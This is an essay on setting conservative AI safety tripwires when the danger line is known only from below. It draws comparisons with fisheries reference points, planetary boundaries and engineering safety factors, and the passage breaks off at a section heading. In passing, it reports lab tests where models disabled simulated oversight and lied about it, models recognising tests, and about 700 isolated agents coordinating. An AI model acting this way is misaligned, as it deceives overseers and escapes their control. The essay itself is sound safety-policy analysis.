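# Setting conservative tripwire thresholds when the true danger line is unknown

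## What is known when a danger line is known only from below?

In AI safety policy, a tripwire is a preset level of capability or behaviour at which safeguards on an AI model must start. The safeguards might be filters that block questions about growing pathogens, or tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Developers want these measures working before a model reaches the danger line, the level at which severe harm becomes likely without safeguards. Severe harm here means damage on the scale that Holden Karnofsky (2024) considered in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, where he looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion.

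Nobody knows where the danger line is. Developers have only a lower bound, the highest level so far observed without severe harm, and they presume the line is somewhere above it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

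The practice of writing down triggers in advance dates from 2023. That September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy on the pattern "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, credits these "if-then commitments" to the evaluation group METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the British government, among others. People could support them without agreeing on how soon dangerous models would arrive. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that a sceptic might expect such a commitment to require little beyond the testing. By late 2024 sixteen companies had announced that they would write broadly similar frameworks, although Karnofsky observed that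 the tripwires already published came with no explanation of the method behind them.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measured how much a model could help someone cause severe harm. The strongest model in wide use without known severe harm scores 40, and the danger line lies somewhere above that, perhaps at 45, perhaps at 90. No developer has such a scale, and real policies keep separate thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers.

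### Scores, capabilities and harm

Testers can observe only a model's test scores. Policies usually place the tripwire at a capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tripwires exist because of the harm that might follow. Test scores, capability and harm are easy to confuse, and research on biology shows how much they can differ.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model on the Virology Capabilities Test correctly answered 43.8% of its specialised questions about laboratory problems, against 22.1% for virologists working within their own areas of expertise. In a randomised study of 153 novices, however, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks modelled on parts of a virologist's workflow, though they made modestly more progress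 on intermediate steps. The test score alone therefore does not establish that anybody with an internet connection now has a better adviser than most experts. Novices did benefit on digital tasks. Across eight sets of such tasks relevant to biosecurity, those with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the studies measured different things. They also cite a dissenting analysis, according to which researchers have overstated the barrier of hands-on skill and current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The laboratory study is the closest of these to the harm in question, and it is decent evidence that the mid-2025 models it tested were no substitute for laboratory training. However, a result short of statistical significance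 does not rule out a real effect, and the study cannot show where the danger line lies for later models.

A test score can overstate or understate a model's capability. A model may do well because it memorised similar problems during training, and then fail on a new one. It may also do badly because the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation, which uses tools, prompting and extra computing time to draw out a model's full ability, can uncover skills that a plain test missed. Harm also depends on conditions outside the model. Somebody must want to do the damage, obtain the materials, carry out the physical work and escape notice while doing it.

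### Why the evidence stops at a lower bound

The Carnegie Endowment describes an experiment that would come close to locating the danger line for weapons. Researchers would give determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise some basic equipment and access to the model, instruct them to produce and release a particular weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, because participants who succeeded would release a real weapon.

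Researchers therefore use substitutes. They can ask volunteers to attempt the hardest steps with a harmless organism. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a version in which novices simulate the core sequence of an attack with and without a model, and researchers measure the difference. Such trials are slow and expensive. Anthropic, which supported a large one, found that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Most testing has relied on questions, which are much cheaper but easier than the dangerous task itself.

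Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is below the danger line, since a model that cannot answer questions about biology can hardly coach an amateur through building a weapon. Passing proves very little, because a model may answer every question and still be of no practical use to an attacker. For this situation, Karnofsky proposed preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could feasibly run, such as having the model take an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but developers would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that they should then act on the strong possibility that the model has it.

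No AI-assisted catastrophe of the relevant kind has occurred, so the historical record also has no data point that marks a level as too high. The absence of harm at lower levels is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a model scoring 40 had a 50% chance of causing severe harm in each year of wide use. A year would still pass without severe harm half the time. If the chance were 1%, a year would pass without severe harm 99% of the time, so one such year favours the 1% hypothesis over the 50% hypothesis by only about two to one.

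It may also be that few people have tried to cause harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the number, capacity and willingness of malicious users, and how well society has prepared, among the factors besides a model's capabilities that determine risk. A model could already be capable enough to give a competent terrorist group decisive help, even if no such group has used it yet.

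A model's safe record with safeguards is also poor evidence of what it would do without them. The danger line is by definition the level at which harm becomes likely without safeguards, but some of the harmless experience to date comes from models that had them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional protections because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons.

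### When the lower bound fails

A lower bound of 40 on the illustrative scale depends on the tools people had at the time, the number of people using them, and the protections around the model. If any of these changes, a model that still scores 40 on the old test may no longer be safe.

The most familiar case is scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it plan a task, call other programs and act on their output. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a scaffolded system for gene editing that junior researchers used to carry out successful experiments. Scaffolding can make a system more capable than the bare model, and can also produce help that the bare model would have withheld. Developers also add ability after the initial training in other ways, such as refining a model for specific tasks or letting it compute for longer before answering. A bound that testers established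 on the day of release may therefore be out of date even if nobody has trained a new model from scratch.

The risk from a model also depends on how many people use it. Bengio and colleagues put the users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week. If one user in 100 million had both the intention and the skill to use a model for mass violence (again an illustrative figure), a trial among 100 million people would include one such person on average, while use of the same model by 700 million would include seven. Running many copies together can also have effects that running one copy would not. About 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to coordinate on goals that none could achieve alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

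Theft of a model's weights is probably the change that most weakens evidence from past safe use. Years of harmless use behind the company's own filters would then offer little reassurance. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the Carnegie Endowment warns that anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo that training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data does not fully solve the problem either. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, according to Chan and colleagues.

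Conditions can also improve. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where early AI-assisted incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, and so reduce the potential for damage before it became very large. The danger line depends on the world as well as the model, so it can move up or down even if the model doesn't change.

### What a threshold can measure

A capability threshold is a tripwire based on what a model can do, such as advising a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Capability thresholds have become the most common kind of tripwire. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that this is because capability is more closely tied to harm than training compute is, and is easier to measure than risk.

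Behaviour thresholds concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The distinction matters most for loss of control, where Bengio and colleagues treat a harmful propensity, the capability to act on it and a deployment that offers the opportunity as separate conditions. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of a commitment that someone might have written in 2020, which was to pause development if AI exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The essay argues that models have now done this, or nearly. Whether they have depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. A threshold that counts a single provoked instance has therefore already been crossed, while one that requires a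 regular pattern in ordinary use may not have been. Models also regularly recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is uncertain evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and places extra duties on their providers. Compute is easy to count and forecast, but Koessler and colleagues recommend it only as a first filter because it is so far removed from harm. Figures that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 support this view. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some at the frontier, took no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at that figure, so it would have missed these models. The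 forum commenter backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

A newer proposal would measure training progress more directly, using pretraining loss, which is how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss means a stronger model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested using it to set limits that companies would agree not to pass until their ability to monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities within a certain range of loss but admits to not knowing what they will be, so the proposal openly sets a limit without knowing where the danger line is. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), soon objected in *Measuring model capabilities for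 pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out the second stage of training, where models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison of loss per piece would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

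Estimated risk is the most direct basis for a threshold. Under US aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI would cap the added probability of, say, a successful biological attack. Regulators can set such a number for aviation because it has long records and well-understood ways of failing, and AI has neither. Koessler and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on it in practice. This seems sensible, though guesswork in the risk estimate carries over to the capability threshold.

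### If the line is a slope

The evidence on who benefits from AI suggests that total risk rises gradually as models improve, rather than jumping at a single danger line. According to Chan and colleagues, people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Lone actors get information and troubleshooting but still struggle with the physical work, whereas organised groups can pool their skills and make more of the same help. State programmes may gain less in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter when they already have the staff and laboratories. Models would therefore become dangerous in different people's hands at different levels of capability.

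After two and a half years, Anthropic judged preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to argue that it was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Such a zone is what one would expect if the danger increased gradually, but imperfect tests could also produce one around a sharp line.

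When risk rises gradually, the position of the danger line depends partly on how much risk people will accept. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of severe harm without safeguards is 0.1% for a model at 50, 1% at 60 and 10% at 75. Someone who thinks society should accept at most 1% a year will put the danger line at 60, while someone who will accept only 0.1% will put it at 50, even if they agree on all the facts about the model. A tripwire then marks the point where a developer or regulator has decided the risk is unacceptable without safeguards.

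When the danger line is known only from below, it is also natural to set more than one threshold. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In many industries, operators between two such limits must keep reducing risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer could likewise require closer testing at a lower threshold and strict security at a higher one, so that a mistake about any single threshold would matter less.

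## How far below the best guess should a tripwire sit?

If a tripwire is set too low, it fires while the model is still below the danger line, and the developer adds safeguards before they are needed. Filters block legitimate researchers, products ship late, and engineers spend months on security. A tripwire set too high fires after the model has crossed the line, when people have already been using a dangerous model without protection. Lowering the tripwire makes it less likely to fire too late but lengthens the period of unneeded safeguards. How far to lower it depends on how bad each mistake is and how unsure the developer is about the line.

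### When the cost grows with the size of the mistake

Take the illustrative scale from 0 to 100 again, with its lower bound of 40. Suppose the loss is *k* for every point the tripwire sits below the danger line and *h* for every point it sits above. A tripwire at 50 then leads to a loss of 20*k* if the line is at 70, and 5*h* if the line is at 45.

Now suppose the developer considers raising the tripwire by one point. If the line is higher still, the change saves *k*, because there is one point less of unneeded safeguards. If the tripwire is already above the line, the change adds *h*. Let P be the probability that the line lies below the tripwire. Raising the tripwire pays as long as *k*(1 − P) is larger than *h*P. P grows as the tripwire rises, so at some point the two sides are equal, and there the expected cost is lowest:

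*k*(1 − P) = *h*P, which gives P = *k*/(*k* + *h*).

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. The seller loses one amount on each unsold paper and another on each missed sale. In the AI case, P is the chance of a late trigger that the developer should accept. If a late trigger is as bad as an early one, P is one half and the tripwire belongs at the median estimate of the danger line, with no margin.

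To get a number, the developer also needs a view about where the line might be. Suppose the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100. The chance that it lies below a tripwire at *t* is (*t* − 40)/60, so the best tripwire is at 40 + 60*k*/(*k* + *h*). The table gives illustrative results for three ratios of *h* to *k*, and also for a narrower range with the same midpoint.

| Cost of a point too early : a point too late | Accepted chance of a late trigger | Tripwire if the line is between 40 and 100 | Tripwire if the line is between 60 and 80 |
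|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 70 | 70 |
| 1:9 | 10% | 46 | 62 |
| 1:99 | 1% | 40.6 | 60.2 |

The best guess is 70 in both ranges. At a ratio of 1:9, the margin is 24 points in the wide range and 8 in the narrow one, because it grows in proportion to the width of the range. In the wide range, moving from 1:1 to 1:9 lowers the tripwire by 24 points, but moving from 1:9 to 1:99 lowers it by only another 5.4. Two people who agree that late triggers are much worse can therefore disagree tenfold about how much worse and still put the tripwire in nearly the same place.

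Underestimating how much worse late triggers are than early ones also does more harm than overestimating it. On the same illustrative scale, count each point of unneeded safeguards as a loss of 1. If the true ratio is 1:9, a tripwire at 46 has an expected loss of 27, while one at 70 has an expected loss of 75. If the true ratio is 1:1, the expected loss is 24.6 at 46 and 15 at 70. Wrongly assuming a ratio of 1:1 therefore adds 48 to the expected loss, while wrongly assuming 1:9 adds 9.6. A developer who is unsure between these two ratios should lean towards the lower tripwire.

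Developers can use the same arithmetic to estimate the value of research into the danger line. Suppose a study could show whether the line is between 40 and 60, between 60 and 80, or between 80 and 100 (the numbers are again illustrative, with a ratio of 1:9). The developer would then move the tripwire from 46 to 42, 62 or 82. The expected loss would fall from 27 to 9, so the study would be worth up to 18, equivalent to avoiding 18 points of unneeded safeguards. Nearly two thirds of that value comes from the possibility that the line is in the top third, where a tripwire at 46 would have imposed safeguards far too soon. Developers who dislike early triggers have a strong commercial reason to pay for this research, though they must accept that it may also lower the tripwire.

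These results assume that the line is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, and nobody has good grounds for that assumption. With the same illustrative range and 1:9 ratio, the tripwire moves from 46 to about 53 if the line is most likely to be at 70 and the probability falls steadily to zero at 40 and 100. If equal percentage increases in the score are equally likely to contain the line, which puts more weight on low values, the tripwire moves to about 44.

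### When any late trigger is a disaster

A loss that grows with each point the tripwire is too high suits harms that build up gradually, such as fraud. It suits a pandemic or the theft of a model's weights less well, because the damage may be just as great at one point too high as at twenty. For such cases it is better to treat a late trigger as a single fixed loss, H.

On the illustrative range from 40 to 100, raising the tripwire by one point from *t* saves *k* if the line is higher, which has a probability of (100 − *t*)/60. It also adds a one in 60 chance of losing H, because the line may lie within the added point. The expected saving equals the expected loss when *k*(100 − *t*) equals H, so the best tripwire is at 100 − H/*k*.

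If H equals the cost of 50 points of unneeded safeguards, the tripwire sits at 50. If H equals the cost of only 20 points, the tripwire sits at 80, which is above the best guess, and it will fire late two times out of three. This is less reckless than it looks, because a loss that small hardly counts as severe harm. Once H/*k* reaches 60, the tripwire is at 40, the lower bound. A loss of $10 billion, the low end of what Karnofsky counted as severe, would keep it there unless each illustrative point of unneeded safeguards cost more than about $167 million.

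The tripwire stays at 40 whether H/*k* is 60 or 60 million, because the calculation assumes that the line cannot be lower than 40. Better scaffolding or stolen weights can make that assumption false, and then a large enough H would justify a tripwire below 40. If the probabilities instead peak at 70 and fall steadily on both sides, an H/*k* of 60 puts the illustrative tripwire at about 53, because the line is then very unlikely to be just above 40.

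### Choosing without a probability

Decision theorists have proposed rules for people who can list the possible outcomes but do not trust any probabilities for them. One is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying it requires counting all losses, including the cost of safeguards that turn out to be necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost 1 for every point of the scale over which they run, and that each point of dangerous capability without safeguards does harm worth 10. Each point by which the trigger is late saves 1 in safeguards but adds 10 in harm, for a net loss of 9. Each point by which it is early wastes 1, so the ratio of early to late losses is again 1:9.

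For any tripwire above 40, the worst case is a danger line at 40, since that leaves the longest unprotected stretch. With the tripwire at 46, the total loss in that case is 114, made up of 54 from safeguards and 60 from harm. With the tripwire at 40, the loss is 60, all from safeguards. Moving the tripwire below 40 would only increase the loss from safeguards. Under maximin, the tripwire therefore goes at the lower bound, and this holds whenever a point of harm adds more loss than a point of safeguards.

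Minimax regret chooses the tripwire with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the tripwire's cost minus the cost of one placed exactly at the danger line. If the line is at 100, a tripwire at 46 has a regret of 54 because safeguards run unnecessarily for 54 points. If the line is at 40, the regret is also 54 because safeguards start six points late, at a net cost of 9 per point. Any other tripwire has a larger regret at one end of the range. This illustrative answer of 46 is the same as when the line was equally likely to be anywhere in the range, and the two methods agree at every cost ratio when costs rise by a fixed amount per point.

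Minimax regret needs an upper limit on the danger line, and a safe record cannot provide one. The illustrative range stops at 100 only because the scale does. If the line could be as high as 160, the tripwire would move from 46 to 52. If there were no upper limit, perhaps because AI might never make this kind of harm likely, the regret from acting too early could be arbitrarily large for every tripwire, and the rule would give no answer. Maximin needs no upper limit, but it ignores how unlikely the worst case is and depends completely on the lower bound. A developer who admits that the line might be at 30 has to move the tripwire to 30, and it is hard to say how low the bound should go.

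A lower bound alone does not determine where a tripwire should sit. The same illustrative bound of 40 has led to tripwires at 40, 46, 53 and 70, depending on the costs, the assumed probabilities and the attitude to the worst case. Whoever sets the tripwire has to supply these and should state them.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to say what to do when evidence runs out in this way. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A developer therefore can't justify waiting by saying that nobody knows where the danger line is. But people can disagree about which measures are cost-effective, so this version doesn't settle whether an illustrative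 tripwire should sit at 40 or 46.

Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Some AI policies use a similar rule-out standard, under which safeguards start unless the developer can show that the threshold has not been reached. At the extreme, a strong version works much like maximin and puts the tripwire at the lower bound.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including precaution itself, because precautions carry risks too. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, may also slow down someone working on a vaccine. The economist John Harsanyi similarly objected that a person who followed maximin could never cross a street. Such critics prefer a rough probability to none, and would put the tripwire where the expected loss is lowest.

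The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower principle, which uses maximin only under three conditions from John Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes that they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which resolves most of the worry about crossing streets.

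AI developers clearly meet the condition about probabilities, and a biological attack with mass casualties is clearly an unacceptable outcome. Whether they give up little by being cautious depends on the safeguard. A filter on a narrow set of questions about growing pathogens doesn't affect most users, whereas a halt to training could put a company out of business and deprive the public of some useful medicine. Gardiner's version therefore supports a tripwire at the lower bound much more clearly for the filter than for the halt. The cost-ratio rule also supports different tripwires: on the illustrative scale, a filter with a ratio of 1:99 would start at 40.6, and a more disruptive measure with a ratio of 1:9 would start at 46. A single tripwire would start the less disruptive safeguards too late or the more disruptive ones too early.

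### A working rule from fisheries

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches in the north-east Atlantic, has set numerical precautionary levels for many fish stocks since the late 1990s. If the spawning stock, the total weight of fish mature enough to breed, falls too low, it produces fewer young and may not recover. ICES calls the size at which this risk begins the limit level, and it sets a higher precautionary level that serves as the tripwire.

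For many fish stocks, nobody has seen the point at which reproduction begins to fail. ICES's *Report of the Study Group on the Further Development of the Precautionary Approach* (2003) explains that scientists then use the smallest stock size on record as a stand-in for that limit, because nobody knows the risks below it. This is the same kind of evidence as a lower bound in AI, except that it gives an upper bound on the limit. Of the 63 stocks for which ICES had proposed reference levels by 1999, the limit was the lowest observed stock size for 36, and came from data linking stock size to the number of young for only six.

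The precautionary level then follows from a formula, which Magnusson, in *Bpa from Blim*, a page of a software manual, takes from ICES's *Technical Guidelines* (2017):

precautionary level = limit level × exp(1.645σ).

σ measures the error in the latest estimate of the stock, on a logarithmic scale. A σ of 0.2 means that an estimate is typically off by about 20%. The 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, where 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the average. If the estimated stock is at the precautionary level, scientists can be about 95% sure that the true stock is above the limit. When σ is 0.2, the multiplier is exp(1.645 × 0.2), or about 1.39.

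For haddock in the Celtic Sea and neighbouring waters, ICES (2025) sets the limit at 9,227 tonnes, the lowest spawning stock on record, and the precautionary level at 12,822 tonnes, about 1.39 times the limit. For whiting, ICES (2025) applies the same multiplier to a limit of 36,571 tonnes and gets 50,818 tonnes. The whiting limit rests on better evidence, because it is the lowest level from which scientists have seen the stock recover. Both stocks use a default σ, but others have their own. For northern hake, ICES uses a σ of 0.147, which gives a multiplier of 1.27. For blue whiting, ICES (2025) uses 0.246, which gives 1.5.

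A decision-maker who followed the cost-ratio rule would accept the 5% risk of being late if a late point did 19 times as much harm as an early one. ICES starts from an acceptable level of risk rather than a cost ratio, so the 19 is only an interpretation, but it gives some idea of how cautious the standard is.

ICES's margin allows for error in measuring the stock but not for doubt about where the limit is. An earlier meeting of the study group had suggested a margin that did. Scientists would have estimated the point at which reproduction begins to fail, with a range of uncertainty, and set the precautionary level at the 90th percentile of that range. This would have left a 10% chance that the true limit was higher, the same chance that the cost-ratio rule gives at 1:9. The later meeting decided to base the margin on errors in assessing the stock instead.

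The difference matters to anyone copying the formula. Suppose an AI developer treated the illustrative lower bound of 40 as the danger line, and test scores had a σ of 0.2. Dividing 40 by 1.39 would put the tripwire at about 29, so models already in wide use would need new safeguards. The cost-ratio rule, which assumes that scores are exact, never puts the tripwire below 40. The fisheries method is more cautious because it assumes the worst about the limit and then also allows for measurement error. This method can seem excessive when the record is short. For a lightly fished stock that has never been small, the study group suggested using the lowest observed size as the precautionary level rather than the limit. The AI equivalent would be a tripwire at 40.

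Even this careful system relied on uncertain numbers. The study group heard evidence that the formulas substantially understated the error in stock assessments. A comparison of 15 stocks found that newer assessments had revised the lowest observed size upwards in seven cases, by 19% on average, and downwards in eight, by about 21%. Revisions of this size are half the usual margin. Some stocks had also fallen below their previous record low without producing fewer young, which showed that the stand-in limit had been too cautious for them. According to an ICES workshop report (2022), the current guidelines are complex, and the scientists who apply them do not always understand or follow them.

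The response to a crossed threshold is perhaps the most useful part of the system. ICES normally begins to reduce fishing at the precautionary level. Under its *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022), the advised fishing rate falls in proportion to the stock once the stock is below the trigger. If the haddock stock were at 11,000 tonnes, for example, the rate would be 86% of normal. If no level of fishing would bring a stock back above its limit within the forecast year, ICES advises a catch of zero. A false alarm near the trigger therefore costs the fleet fairly little. In the cost-ratio rule, a gradual response makes *k* smaller, which makes it reasonable to put the trigger further from the danger.

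### The safe end of the range

The planetary boundaries framework takes a different approach. Earth scientists introduced it in 2009 to set limits on human interference with nine processes, including climate change, species loss and ocean acidification. They too started from a safe record, the relatively stable conditions of the Holocene, which began about 11,700 years ago. These are the only conditions we know for certain can support modern societies.

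The scientists estimate a range of uncertainty for each process they can quantify. At the safe end, current knowledge suggests a very low probability of crossing a critical threshold or seriously weakening the Earth's resilience. Past the dangerous end, the probability of a devastating change is much higher. They put the boundary at the safe end, citing the precautionary principle. They leave a gap between the boundary and any threshold partly because nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, and partly to give society time to notice warning signs and respond.

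For carbon dioxide, the original range ran from 350 to 550 parts per million. In 2015 the scientists lowered the top of the range to 450 because of new evidence, but left the boundary at 350. A cost-ratio rule with a ratio of 1:9 would have moved the boundary from 370 to 360, assuming the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere in the range. If scientists put the boundary at the safe end, they don't have to agree on probabilities, costs or the top of the range. On the illustrative AI scale, this approach would put the tripwire at 40.

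Someone still has to judge where the safe end is, and for some processes there is little evidence to base that judgement on. The 2015 boundary for biodiversity intactness, which compares the abundance of wild species with pre-industrial levels, was 90%, with a range of uncertainty down to 30%. Chemical pollution had no range, because the scientists could not yet suggest a boundary. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Table of the nine planetary boundaries* records their position that year that thresholds were possible but largely unknown.

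The boundaries also have no automatic consequences. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* reported in September 2025 that carbon dioxide had reached 423 parts per million. A boundary at the safe end gives people time to respond, but carbon dioxide has already risen nearly three quarters of the way from the boundary to the high-risk level of 450. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* again counts seven of the nine boundaries as breached. In fisheries, ICES at least changes the catch it recommends the following year when a stock falls below its trigger.

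## How do engineers choose a safety factor?

ICES multiplies a limit by a number such as 1.39 to get its precautionary level. Engineers have used similar numbers, called safety factors, since the nineteenth century. A safety factor is the strength of a part divided by the largest load it is allowed to carry. A cable that breaks at 30 tonnes and is allowed to lift at most 10 has a safety factor of 3, or a margin of 20 tonnes.

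Builders added extra strength to their work long before anyone quantified it. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) traces the term "safety factor" to an 1858 book by the engineer William Rankine. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

### What the reserve is for

According to Hansson, standard accounts of structural mechanics list five things a safety factor should cover: loads heavier than expected, material weaker than expected, errors in the theory of how the part fails, ways of failing that nobody foresaw, and human error. Engineers can often measure how much loads and materials vary, but they have no comparable data on their own mistakes or on a kind of failure that has never happened.

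The NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen take a narrower view in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. They argue that the factor covers loads above the design limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. In their view, it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, weak material or misdrilled holes, and it is luck if the reserve prevents a failure in those cases.

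Engineers choose different safety factors largely because they take different precautions elsewhere. Aerospace manufacturers test samples of their alloys and assume a low value for the strength before they apply the factor, so the factor doesn't also need to cover weak metal. A builder without such tests needs the factor to cover that risk too, so a factor that is adequate in one industry may be too small in another.

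### Where the numbers come from

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Factor of safety* (2023) sets a factor of 1.5 for transport aircraft. The structure must withstand one and a half times the limit load, which is roughly the heaviest load designers expect in service.

Engineers did not derive the aircraft safety factor of 1.5 from a theory. In the early 1920s the usual factor for American military aircraft was about 2, though designers interpreted it in different ways. The Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. One reason was that aircraft already flying safely turned out to have a factor of about 1.5. Zipay and colleagues reject some engineers' belief that the number came from an aluminium alloy that breaks at about 1.5 times the stress that permanently bends it, because the Air Corps had chosen 1.5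 before it began to use the alloy. The same ratio for other aircraft materials of the period ranged from 1.25 to 1.85.

Weight is the main reason to keep the safety factor low. Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering it from 1.5 to 1.4 would save 4% of an aircraft's structural weight, and that lowering it to 1.25 would save 10.5%. The values they give for spacecraft vary with how well engineers have tested the structure and how closely they can control the loads.

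| Structure | Factor | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transport aircraft | 1.5 | Experience with aircraft in service |
| Metal spacecraft structures | 1.4 (minimum) | Saves weight, with closer control of loads in flight |
| Metal parts of the Hubble Space Telescope | 2.0 | Engineers relied on analysis without a strength test |
| Launch shroud of the Skylab space station | 3.0 | Engineers relied on analysis without a strength test |

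The safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft began with an Air Force study of the booster for a planned spaceplane. NASA made up for the lower factor by updating the flight software on launch day to limit the loads during ascent, restricting how its craft could fly on re-entry, and using instruments to check its structural models against real flights. When engineers from across the agency wrote a common standard in the 1990s, they kept 1.4 as the minimum for both crewed and robotic craft. Going lower would have saved too little weight to justify the added risk.

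Zipay and colleagues call it unacceptable practice to use the larger factors in the table as a substitute for testing, because a factor of 2 cannot make a design safe if its engineers have misunderstood how the load travels through it. A safety factor can also give false comfort, as it did with the seals of the space shuttle Challenger.

Aircraft sometimes need the reserve. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to five times gravity, before the captain regained control. In 1966 turbulence over Japan loaded a BOAC Boeing 707 far beyond its design limit, and it broke up in the air.

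### Why a factor is not a probability

Suppose a part's strength averages 150 and the load on it averages 100, in the same units. The safety factor, taken as the ratio of these averages, is 1.5. Strength varies between parts with a standard deviation of 15, and the load varies with a standard deviation of 10.

The part fails if the load is greater than the strength. On average, strength exceeds load by 50. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18. Engineers divide the average gap by this figure to get the reliability index, β:

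β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(σ²<sub>strength</sub> + σ²<sub>load</sub>) = 50/18.03 = 2.77.

An average part is therefore β = 2.77 standard deviations away from failure. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), or about 0.3%, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

If both standard deviations double, to 30 and 20, the factor is still 1.5, but β falls to 1.39 and the probability of failure rises to about 8%. To get back to 0.3%, the engineers would have to raise the average strength to 200, a factor of 2.

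Real design rules avoid part of this problem because they do not compare averages. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe a common method in building design. Engineers typically take a high value for the load, which 95% of loads stay below, and a low value for the strength, which 95% of parts exceed. After they multiply the load by one factor and divide the strength by another, the strength must still be at least as large as the load. In the example with the smaller deviations, the high load is 116 and the low strength is 125, so the design passes if the product of the two factors is at most about 1.08. With the doubled deviations, the load is 133 and the strength is 101, so the design fails even without the factors.

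A small change in the factor can also have a large effect on risk. Zipay and colleagues offer a simple model in which every part has exactly the required strength and loads follow a normal distribution. If the limit load is three standard deviations out, a structure with a factor of 1.5 breaks only under a load 4.5 standard deviations out, which has a chance of about one in 290,000. Lowering the factor to 1.4 saves 4% in weight but raises the chance of failure to about one in 75,000, roughly four times as high.

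### Should engineers calculate the probability instead?

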